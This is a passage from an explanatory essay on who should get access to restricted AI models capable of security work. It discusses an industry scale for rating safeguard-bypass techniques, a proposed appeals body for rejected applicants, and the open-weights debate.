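Anthropic is also drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for rating techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale measures how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easily an attacker could use it or others could find it. A similar scale for applicants might at least let people compare refusals by different developers.

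A shared body would raise problems of authority and liability. If it could force OpenAI to admit someone, OpenAI would reasonably ask who is liable if that person attacks a bank. If it could only advise, a rejected applicant might win an appeal and still have no access. Companies that agree to refuse the same people could also face problems under competition law. Egan and Heim anticipated this problem for cloud companies and asked the government to publish guidance on what competitors may tell one another.

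The body could hear only appeals about facts, such as whether a residence permit is genuine or a firm employs two certified testers, and leave each developer to decide what its model will do for people who meet the conditions. This would correct many of the mistakes that applicants complain about without forcing developers to serve customers they consider dangerous.

### Should access be open?

Others object to restricting access at all. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in 2024 that openly published models keep power from concentrating in a few companies. In security, restricted access has so far favoured large organisations in rich countries, although a hospital in Kenya runs much of the same software as one in Ohio and attackers can reach both. Project Glasswing began with companies such as Amazon and Apple, though its June expansion reached more than fifteen countries. The American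 government first let Mythos 5 return for American organisations, while Glasswing's foreign partners waited.

The usual reply is that a developer can close an account but can't take back a model's weights after publishing them. A poor hospital also benefits if a well-equipped company repairs the hospital's software first, provided the repairs reach the hospital and somebody there installs them.

How much restricting access helps defenders depends partly on how far ahead the restricted model is. If Anthropic is right that many weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, restricting that ability mostly inconveniences defenders. Restrictions give defenders time when only Mythos has the ability, but that is also when a hospital in Kenya has the most reason to ask who gets to use it.
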